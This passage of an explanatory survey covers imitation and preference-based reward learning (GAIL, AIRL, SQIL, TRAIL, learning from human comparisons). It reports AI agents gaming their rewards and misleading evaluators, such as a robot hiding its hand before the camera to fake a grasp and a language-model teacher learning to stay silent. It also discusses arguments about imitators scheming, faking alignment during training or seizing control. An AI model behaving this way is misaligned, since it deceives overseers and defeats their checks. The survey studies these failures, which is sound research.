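| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 51 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 / 25 | −494 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 32 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 1,612 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 1,397 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | −11.0 / −4.8 | −67.2 / −8.3 | −4.1 |

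GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning on the five running and hopping tasks. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did better. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored lower than random actions, which score −43 on average.

Ho and Ermon kept only every 20th step of each demonstration to make the tasks harder, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out. This favors GAIL in the comparison, because cloning is competitive when it has the complete demonstrations. GAIL also needed 25 million steps of practice on most of these tasks and 75 million on the humanoid, while cloning needs none. That much practice is feasible in a simulator, but a physical robot would wear out before finishing it.

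### AIRL: a reward that outlasts the discriminator

When GAIL succeeds, it leaves behind a good policy and a useless reward. The final discriminator gives 0.5 to everything, so nobody can use it to train a second agent or to retrain the first after the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called AIRL, which builds the optimal-discriminator formula into the network:

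$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The training procedure can look up π(a|s), the agent's own probability of taking the action, so the network has to learn only f. In the braking example, training ends with D = 0.5 and the agent braking 80% of the time. This requires exp f to be 0.8 for braking and 0.2 for not braking, so f is −0.22 and −1.61 respectively. So f still encodes a preference for braking, even though D is the same for both actions.

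That preference belongs to one environment, though. If the only way through a maze is on the left, f will favour going left, and it will still do so after someone moves the gap to the right. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. The function g is the reward itself and depends only on the current state. The h terms have the same form as FLORA's progress reward, and they absorb the value of moving towards the goal in this particular maze. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. The proof also assumes that the operator acts optimally in the maximum-entropy sense.

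AIRL was tested by changing the environment and training a new agent on the learned reward. In a maze whose opening had moved from left to right, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led agents to the goal. Rewards that could also depend on actions sent agents along the old path, which was now blocked. Another test used a four-legged "ant" with two legs disabled and shrunk. An agent trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A GAIL policy carried over from the intact ant scored −59 and did not move forward. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so a good part of the performance was still lost with AIRL's reward.

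When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. In this setting, restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its score on the half-cheetah task from 1,840 to 892. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still credits AIRL with rewards that carry over to new dynamics better than GAIL's, but adds that it can require a lot of computation.

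### SQIL: similar scores from a constant reward

SQIL, the method of Reddy and colleagues, has no discriminator. It gives the operator's transitions a reward of 1 and the agent's a reward of 0, and it draws half of every training batch from each. If the operator brakes in 80 of 100 encounters with the slowing car and the agent brakes in 20 of 100, the average reward across the braking records is 0.8, which is also the optimal discriminator's score for braking.

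As the agent learns to brake like the operator, more braking records with a reward of 0 enter its experience, and the average reward for braking falls towards 0.5. Reddy and colleagues stopped training once the error in the agent's value estimates settled, and found that the falling reward then did no harm. They did not prove that SQIL would match the operator's behaviour if it had unlimited demonstrations.

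SQIL performed comparably to GAIL on the humanoid and half-cheetah tasks. In the lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar start, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time, GAIL 67%, and cloning 7%.

### Irrelevant details

A discriminator is trained to use any difference between the operator's data and the agent's, even one unrelated to the task. If the operator's recordings are slightly brighter, the discriminator can use brightness alone to score every demonstration 1 and every action of the agent 0. The agent then gets the same reward whatever it does. The problem grows as the agent improves, because the relevant differences shrink and only irrelevant ones remain.

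Żołna, Reed and colleagues demonstrated this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. An episode earned one point for every step on which the task was complete, up to 200. A GAIL agent with extra safeguards scored about 165 at lifting a red block. When the researchers added two blocks to the table that were irrelevant to the task, its score dropped to about 30. Cloning did about as well with the added blocks as without them.

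The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The agent performed much better when its training episodes started from positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use starting positions to tell the agent from the human. The discriminator also classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's.

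Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before anyone has done anything useful, so the operator and agent can differ there only in irrelevant ways. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, so that it unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. With the extra blocks on the table, TRAIL scored about 180. It also coped with a gripper of a different colour from the one in the demonstrations, a change that degraded the GAIL agent's performance.

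TRAIL depended on two other measures. The researchers randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, and without this the score with extra blocks fell to about 10. They also ended an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed high for ten steps. This kept successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator could still use success to identify the operator. Spectral normalisation, a generic regulariser that limits how sharply a network's output can change, helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead treats the training data as coming from several settings and penalises the discriminator for relying on cues that do not hold across them.

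Żołna and colleagues also tested a rule nearly the same as SQIL's by replacing the discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for the operator's frames and 0 for the agent's. These agents reached about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting and made no progress with the extra blocks. A fixed reward cannot depend on an irrelevant detail, but it may give too little guidance on a hard task. A good discriminator gives a lot of guidance, as TRAIL reached the operator's level on four tasks, while an agent trained on the true reward, given only on completion, solved one.

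### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. An episode that ends pays nothing further, so an agent can gain by keeping it going, even when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The operator goes from start to middle to goal. Suppose the agent goes from the middle back to the start once before finishing. The optimal discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from start to middle, 2/3 to the step to the goal, and 0 to the step back. With γ = 0.99, the operator's route earns

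$$0.69+0.99\times1.10=1.78$$

and the detour earns

$$0.69+0+0.98\times0.69+0.97\times1.10=2.44$$

The agent therefore prefers the detour, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the step back as foreign to the operator.

The same bias helps the agent on tasks where the goal is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so that the reward carried no information about the demonstrations. The hopping robot still reached about a third of the operator's score and beat cloning. But when a simulated arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, GAIL failed completely with 600 human demonstrations. Some of GAIL's success on hopping and walking may therefore come from the sign of its reward.

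Switching to log D, which is never positive, reverses the bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested both versions in small grid worlds. With log D, agents learned to reach the goal in the simpler worlds even when the discriminator's output was stuck at 0.5, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. In worlds with other ways to end the episode, such as stepping into lava or opening the wrong door, agents failed to learn the task.

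Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the discriminator score the state of being finished. They extend every episode, the operator's and the agent's, with an artificial final state that repeats forever. If the operator finishes early, being finished is typical of the operator and so earns a high reward. The arm then learned quickly from the same human demonstrations. However, the designer must be able to modify the environment, and *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the change turns a task with an end into an endless one.

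Jena and colleagues also object that the artificial state looks the same whether the agent reached the goal or the lava. In their three worlds with wrong exits, the method settled on inferior policies. They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which AIRL also uses. It is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below, so loops and early exits both reduce the agent's total reward. Under an ideal discriminator, the operator's action earns a fixed reward and any other action incurs a penalty of the same size. They prove that following the operator to the end then earns more reward than looping or exiting early.

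Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a problem with that reward. An untrained agent is easy to recognise, so early in training it earns a negative reward at almost every step. At D = 0.1, for example, the reward is −2.2 per step, and the agent learns to end the episode before it learns anything else. The proof by Jena and colleagues compares finished strategies, so it does not cover this early phase. Their episodes also lasted about ten steps, while a walking robot has to stay upright much longer. The recommended reward probably suits short tasks with several exits, and the artificial final state suits tasks where staying alive matters.

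AIRL's guarantee has a related gap, because AIRL recovers the true reward only up to a constant. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but if lengths vary, adding 1 to the reward for every step makes longer episodes more attractive.

### Unstable training

In GAIL, the agent's reward changes every round. Ho and Ermon limited how much each update could change the policy, so that one noisy estimate could not make it much worse. This was not always enough. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues' GAIL agent scored −66, about the same as random driving, even from the ordinary start, where the agents trained with cloning and SQIL both drove well. Correcting the episode-length bias made no difference, so the likely cause is the image-based discriminator.

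The signal also becomes less reliable as the agent gets better. Suppose operator and agent both brake 80% of the time, and the discriminator sees 50 encounters from each. By chance, the operator might brake in 42 of them and the agent in 38. The discriminator that best fits those counts gives braking a 0.53 probability of coming from the operator and not braking 0.40, so the agent starts to brake more often, although its rate already matched the operator's. The next batch may push it the other way. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (*Escaping the Verifier*, 2025) had this problem with language models. They stabilised training by having the discriminator compare two answers side by side, allowing it to declare a tie, and mixing in old examples.

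Kostrikov and colleagues also reuse old data, training both the discriminator and the agent on everything the agent has done so far. This cut the practice needed by a factor of ten on average. The discriminator therefore compares the operator with a mixture of all the agent's past policies rather than only its current one. Reweighting the data could correct for this, but the method worked well without it. A discriminator trained this way can easily overfit, so they added a gradient penalty, which discourages its output from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

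## Whether an agent that imitates its operator is safe: the block-stacking example

A copycat agent predicts what its operator would do and then does it. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not scheme to take over the world unless its operator would do so in its place. Christiano considers this protection unusually simple, robust and easy to understand.

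Christiano thinks two obvious objections to imitating a person can be answered. A person may be worse at the task than a machine could be, but the machine can imitate a person who has help from another AI. A person is also never quite in the machine's situation, but they can operate the machine by remote control, so that their recorded outputs have the same format as the machine's. Christiano's main objection is that a machine usually can't copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may be useless.

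### The case for safety

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a version of the safety claim for an imitator that can ask its operator for help. The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the operator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another assigns them 50% each. The imitator takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%, and asks the operator the remaining 20% of the time. As the models come to agree, it asks less often. In a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

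If an event would be extremely unlikely with the operator in charge, the theorem guarantees that it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound is loose because it shrinks far more slowly than the event's probability under the operator. The proof also assumes that one of the candidate models describes the operator exactly, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make an informal argument about advanced systems trained by supervised learning to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, but an advanced imitator should be a good one. Anyone who predicts otherwise needs to explain carefully how the training would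 go wrong.

Cohen and Hutter answer six such accounts, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that pursues a goal of its own. One account, from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), is that a system has to learn something like planning to imitate a person who plans, and it may learn the wrong version. For example, people plan over a limited horizon, and the system might learn to plan without the limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and nobody in the data took over the world to be sure of finishing a job. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the two kinds of planning apart.

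Krueger had already questioned this kind of reply in a 2019 forum discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*. Neural networks may suddenly learn to plan but pick up the human limits on planning only later, with a dangerous period in between. That period probably matters only if the system can affect the world during training or if training stops too soon.

In another account, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction requires deciding what to think about, that the subroutine making those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and that control over humanity would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's decisions have never visibly affected anything outside the computation it is part of. The simplest model that fits its experience is one in which its decisions have no such effects, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

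Cohen and Hutter are less sure of their answer to a concern based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The concern is that a subroutine with its own goals might imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the subroutine would only approve the human-like action that another part of the network had computed, so they expect training to replace it with something that always approves. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that it gets more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

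The claim about people is also open to question. Nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so history offers little evidence of what people would do with them. Commenters in *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that people are mostly harmless while they have little power, and that an imitation might realise it is an imitation, which no one in its training data had experienced. The proposer wanted to record households of people working at a computer and run many fast copies of them to prevent the creation of dangerous AI. The proposer thought these risks were minor compared with the usual ones from AI, as long as the people were well adjusted. The premise about extinction seems more plausible, because even most would-be dictators want people to rule over.

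A practical objection in the same discussion was that an imitator has to reproduce many human details irrelevant to its task, so a developer who skips them may build a dangerous agent first. The proposer replied that an agent capable of taking over the world would also have to model people well.

### The robot that always drops the blocks

Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator imitates well, but Christiano gives an example of a robot that can't. A person is training it to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the person does.

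The designer would want the robot to stack slowly, which the person never does. Training for similarity selects something else. A common measure of how far one pattern of behaviour departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot},\text{person})=\sum_x P_{\text{robot}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{robot}}(x)}{P_{\text{person}}(x)}$$

Here x runs over the possible results of a trial (stacked in 3 seconds, stacked in 10 seconds, dropped), and the divergence is measured in *nats*. If the robot always drops the blocks, the sum has one term, 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks in 10 seconds, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The table also gives the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing on a given trial, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises.

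| Robot's policy | Same result as the person | KL(robot, person) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drop | 5% | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Drop 5%, stack slowly 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 0.66 |
| Always stack slowly | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Always dropping the blocks is the best available imitation on all three measures, but it is still a poor one. An observer who guessed "robot" whenever the blocks fell and "human" otherwise would be right 97.5% of the time, given equal numbers of trials from the robot and the human. No other policy available to the robot would make the two harder to tell apart.

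GAIL would train the robot to drop the blocks. If we treat a whole trial as one action, the discriminator soon learns that only the robot stacks slowly, so slow stacking gets zero reward. Dropping the blocks gets a positive reward because the person sometimes drops them too. Even when the robot drops them every time, the discriminator gives dropping a score of 0.05/1.05 = 0.048, for a reward of about 0.05.

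On any single trial, this robot does nothing the person wouldn't do, but over many trials its behavior differs from the person's. The person would fail ten times in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts, while the robot does it every time. So a rule that permits each action separately can still permit a pattern that the operator would practically never produce.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a bound on KL divergence in the same direction as the one in the table. It limits the imitator's ability to cause events that the operator wouldn't, but the imitator may still never cause some events that the operator would. Here the person stacks the tower quickly 95% of the time, and the robot never does. Their theorem doesn't cover the robot, though, because it assumes that the imitator and operator can take the same actions.

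Robotics researchers have run into the same mismatch. In *To Follow or not to Follow*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019) noted that a learner often can't copy a demonstration step by step when it or its surroundings differ from those in the demonstration. They proposed a method that imitates selectively.

### Comparing only the result

The designer can also change which aspects of behaviour the comparison measures. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, jessicat (2016) suggested scoring rules that put more weight on the aspects that matter most. If the comparison records only whether the tower stands, fast and slow stacking count as the same behaviour. Always dropping still has a divergence of 3.0 nats, but always stacking slowly now has a divergence of ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats.

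The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and deliberately drops the blocks the other 5%, because this reproduces the person's failure rate. A reward for matching the person's result on each trial would instead favour stacking every time, which matches 95% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the robot that sometimes drops the blocks.

Comparing only the towers gives up some of the safety. jessicat warned that an imitator may act dangerously wherever it doesn't do the task as a person would. A robot that knocked over a lamp while stacking would get a perfect score, since the comparison covers only the tower. This is the feature map problem again, except that here the designer leaves things out on purpose, so that the robot can succeed in its own way. Some training schemes for language models keep the resemblance score and multiply it by a check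 that the answer is correct.

### Collecting stars and meeting halfway

A discriminator can also rely on a behavior that hardly matters but that the agent can't reproduce. Christiano's second example, written with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in mind, is a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star but the agent can't learn to do so. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained against it tries to get stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means.

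Christiano's remedy is for the person to work out what the discriminator has learned and adjust the demonstration, in this case by no longer collecting stars while still playing for a high score. The discriminator then has to find a different rule, and the process repeats. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game. The person tries to pass for the AI but must always complete the task, the AI tries to pass for the person, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart. With the blocks, the person would slow down to 10 seconds so that the robot could copy a successful stack.

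This only works for tasks that the person and the AI can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, each can cross a room, but not in the same way. The person also has to understand the discriminator well enough to fool it, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Because this takes a lot of labour, Christiano suggests involving a person in only some of the AI's decisions after training, picked at random or because the AI may have made a mistake.

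Christiano expects the scheme to be fairly safe because only the person chooses actions for their effects on the world, while the AI just tries to win a guessing game. A discriminator that can recognise a catastrophe would also treat one as evidence that the AI was responsible. The proposer in *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that the AI would have an incentive to take over the world and shut the discriminator off. They then withdrew the objection for the generative adversarial networks of the time, in which the generator encounters the discriminator only through updates to its parameters, but thought the incentive might reappear in other designs.

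### Predicting the operator and being rewarded for resemblance

The same proposer replied to the block-stacking example that the imitator should simply predict what the person would do. A good predictor gives fast stacking a probability of 95% and dropping 5%. It is trained to minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(person, model), which penalises it for giving too little probability to anything the person does. The proposer conceded that the imitator could fail as the robot does if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly, but said it would otherwise learn any human ability that it is able to learn. On this view, asking for slow stacking as well is just wishing for a safe AI that solves problems in its own way.

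The reply works well when the agent can carry out whatever it predicts, as with the keystrokes in the household proposal. It helps less with a robot arm that can't stack blocks quickly, because the arm still has to do something when the model predicts fast stacking, and the prediction doesn't determine what. If the designer rules out fast stacking, KL(person, robot) is infinite for every remaining policy, so the measure can't rank them. Christiano's example therefore still applies to agents that predict actions they can't carry out.

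Training an agent for a resemblance score adds a problem that prediction doesn't have. A predictor can't improve its score once its probabilities are right, but an agent looks for whatever behaviour scores highest. Korbak and Perez (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that simply maximising a reward turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. The braking example is a small case of this, in which the agent brakes every time because it receives a fixed reward for each match. GAIL's retrained discriminator corrects this only if the agent is able to match the operator.

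Cohen and Hutter restrict their argument to supervised learners. They contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. A GAIL agent has features of both, since it learns by reinforcement but is rewarded for being human-like. Their central observation partly applies to it, because attempting a takeover earns little reward if the discriminator classifies takeovers as inhuman. This protection depends on how well the discriminator classifies situations that none of the data covers.

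Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky does not carry over to a reinforcement learning agent, because it depends on a subroutine whose decisions never visibly affected the outside world, while a reinforcement learning agent is trained on the effects of its actions. Such an agent also takes future rewards into account, so if it can influence whatever produces its score, it may gain by doing so. Cohen and Hutter say that a reinforcement learner doesn't choose its actions according to what people want, so it doesn't help that a clever agent could work out what that is.

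A common compromise is to give the agent some other reward and limit how far it can stray from a predictor of human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can fail as well, because a careful predictor can't rule out everything a person would never do. Suppose the person would never throw a block, but the predictor has seen limited data and gives throwing a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that always throws is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the predictor, even though it is infinitely far from the person.

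They proved that, with an idealised predictor, the agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy when something unprecedented happens while adding little KL divergence, however well the people in the data behaved. The increase is smallest when the event and the goal are simple to describe. More data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

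Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher, an unmodified copy of the model played a student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The experiment limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and after the initial divergence needed to fall silent, staying silent added little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably.

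Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent. A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do with certainty something to which the predictor assigns a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers' conversations in the training data consisted of repeated silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people's behaviour than the budget suggested. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the proof concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for some other reason.

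One proposal is to measure the agent's divergence from a cautious imitator that asks for help. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so an agent close to it is at least as close to the person. This replaces the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". At the time of the proposal, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

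Even then, the robot couldn't stack the blocks slowly on its own, because the person never does. Christiano's fallback was to return to maximising either a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for the robot's actions. A rater can see that a standing tower is better than a collapsed one without ever having stacked blocks slowly.

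## The simulated backflip: a reward learned from a person's comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, although nobody could demonstrate the movement in a one-legged body. The operator never controlled the robot and only compared about 900 pairs of short clips of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of the operator's time, during which the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a bonus for height and a few other terms. The robot trained on that formula also flipped, but the team thought it looked much less elegant.

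### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour, and the operator compares them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the operator's answers.

A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs the operator declined to compare. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the total score of each clip to predict which one the operator will choose. The operator never says which moment made a clip better, so the system infers this by finding scores that fit many comparisons at once.

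Christiano and colleagues took care that the agent learned about the task only from the operator. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which can reveal that falling is bad even to an agent that sees no reward. They made all episodes the same length, so the agent had to learn this from the comparisons. The fixed length also rules out the episode-length bias that probably helped GAIL on hopping and walking. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen.

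### Allowing for mistaken answers

An operator who answers every few seconds will sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for this, because its error rate shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed corrects this:

$$P'(A\succ B)=0.9\,P(A\succ B)+0.05$$

The allowance lowers a predicted 88% to 84% and caps every prediction at 95%. Suppose the reward model puts clip A 10 points ahead and the operator picks B. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10 and grows by one with each further point of gap, so the answer has a strong effect on training. With the allowance, the loss is 3 and the effect is less than a thousandth as strong. One mistaken answer therefore does little damage, but the model also learns little from one correct answer when its own prediction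 is badly wrong.

The allowance covers only random slips. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, the model learns it as a preference.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

Most pairs of clips would improve the reward model little, so the system tries to choose informative ones. It trains an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. It puts their outputs on a common scale and rewards the agent with the average. To choose pairs, it draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and shows the operator those on which the three models' predictions vary most.

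Suppose the models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning one comparison, and all give it 50% in another. The average is 50% in both. All the models rate the clips in the second comparison as about equally good, but at least one must be badly wrong about the first, and the operator's answer will help show which.

Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the agent, but disagreement measures only how uncertain the models are about the answer. The models can disagree about behaviour that the agent will soon abandon.

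### Results with human and simulated operators

To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the agent. They compared training on human labels with training on labels from a simulated operator, which always picked the clip with more true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient.

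The four-legged "ant" was an exception, because human labels clearly worked better than simulated ones. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this hint was useful. The true reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the human operators made 5,500 comparisons per game. With simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. They approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Labelling errors and differences between labellers may explain the gap.

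Training on human labels went notably badly in Qbert and notably well in Enduro. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. People also rewarded progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements beat the one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm.

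Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. One of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

The method could also teach goals that the game's score does not reward. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, and a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to move forward on one leg after 800. The researchers judged these behaviours themselves, as they had the backflip.

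Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for an Atari run. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than even perfect scores from a simulated operator, probably because the scores varied so much in size.

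### What happened when the comparisons stopped

In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The labels came from the simulated operator, so human error can't explain the failure.

The reward model had been trained only on clips of early play. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so these clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A model fitted to them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that winning the point is better than just returning the ball. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, add that the model has to estimate the reward in situations where it has had no feedback. If it overestimates, the agent learns to seek those situations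 out.

Continued comparisons correct this because the clips show the agent's new habits. Once an operator prefers a clip of a winning shot to one of an endless rally, the rally is no longer the best option. This works only if the agent occasionally wins a point, since the operator can only compare what the agent has done.

### The hand in front of the camera

More comparisons do not help when the operator can't see the problem. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

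In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the grasping robot's failure to inaccurate human feedback, which they distinguish from a reward model that generalises poorly. The Pong agent exploited a mistake in the reward model that the operator would have corrected, whereas the grasping robot's reward model may have predicted the operator's choices perfectly. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers on the locomotion tasks to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This instruction is a sensible way to keep answers consistent, but it also means the agent is rewarded for what the camera shows.

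Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from an operator with a limited view. If O(s) is what the operator sees of a run s, the reward model learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Here G is the true return, and B is the probability the operator assigns to each run s′ that could have produced that view. The agent therefore receives the return the operator would expect after seeing the clip.

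Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. The robot can try to grasp the object, which works half the time and otherwise fails visibly, or it can hold its hand in front of the object, which always looks like a grasp. An operator who sees what looks like a grasp thinks it is 80% likely to be real. Trying then earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and pretending earns 0.8, although their true values are 0.5 and 0.

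A more suspicious operator doesn't change the outcome. If the operator thinks the picture is only 20% likely to be real, pretending still earns more than trying (0.2 versus 0.1). The operator can't distinguish two identical pictures by comparing them, so the remedy has to change the picture, as the white lines did.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure takes one or both of two forms, provided that a given state always looks the same to the operator and the policy that looks best is not one that is best. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the best policy would, and the operator overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best policy. The hand in front of the camera is an example. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up some true return to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent that installs software might print a long log that the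 operator doesn't want, because a silent success looks the same as a skipped installation. Ordinary training towards G_obs can produce either form without any intention to deceive.

If the designer knows what the operator believes on seeing each view, the reward model can account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small software-installation problems where the standard method had learned the wrong behaviour, and modelling the beliefs produced the best policy in three. Outside such toy problems, nobody has a full description of an operator's beliefs.

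### Reward models that watch robots

Current robot reward models are often vision-language models that score a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. They can score far more attempts than a person could, but they make mistakes that a person would not. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools, where guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models gave it high rewards.

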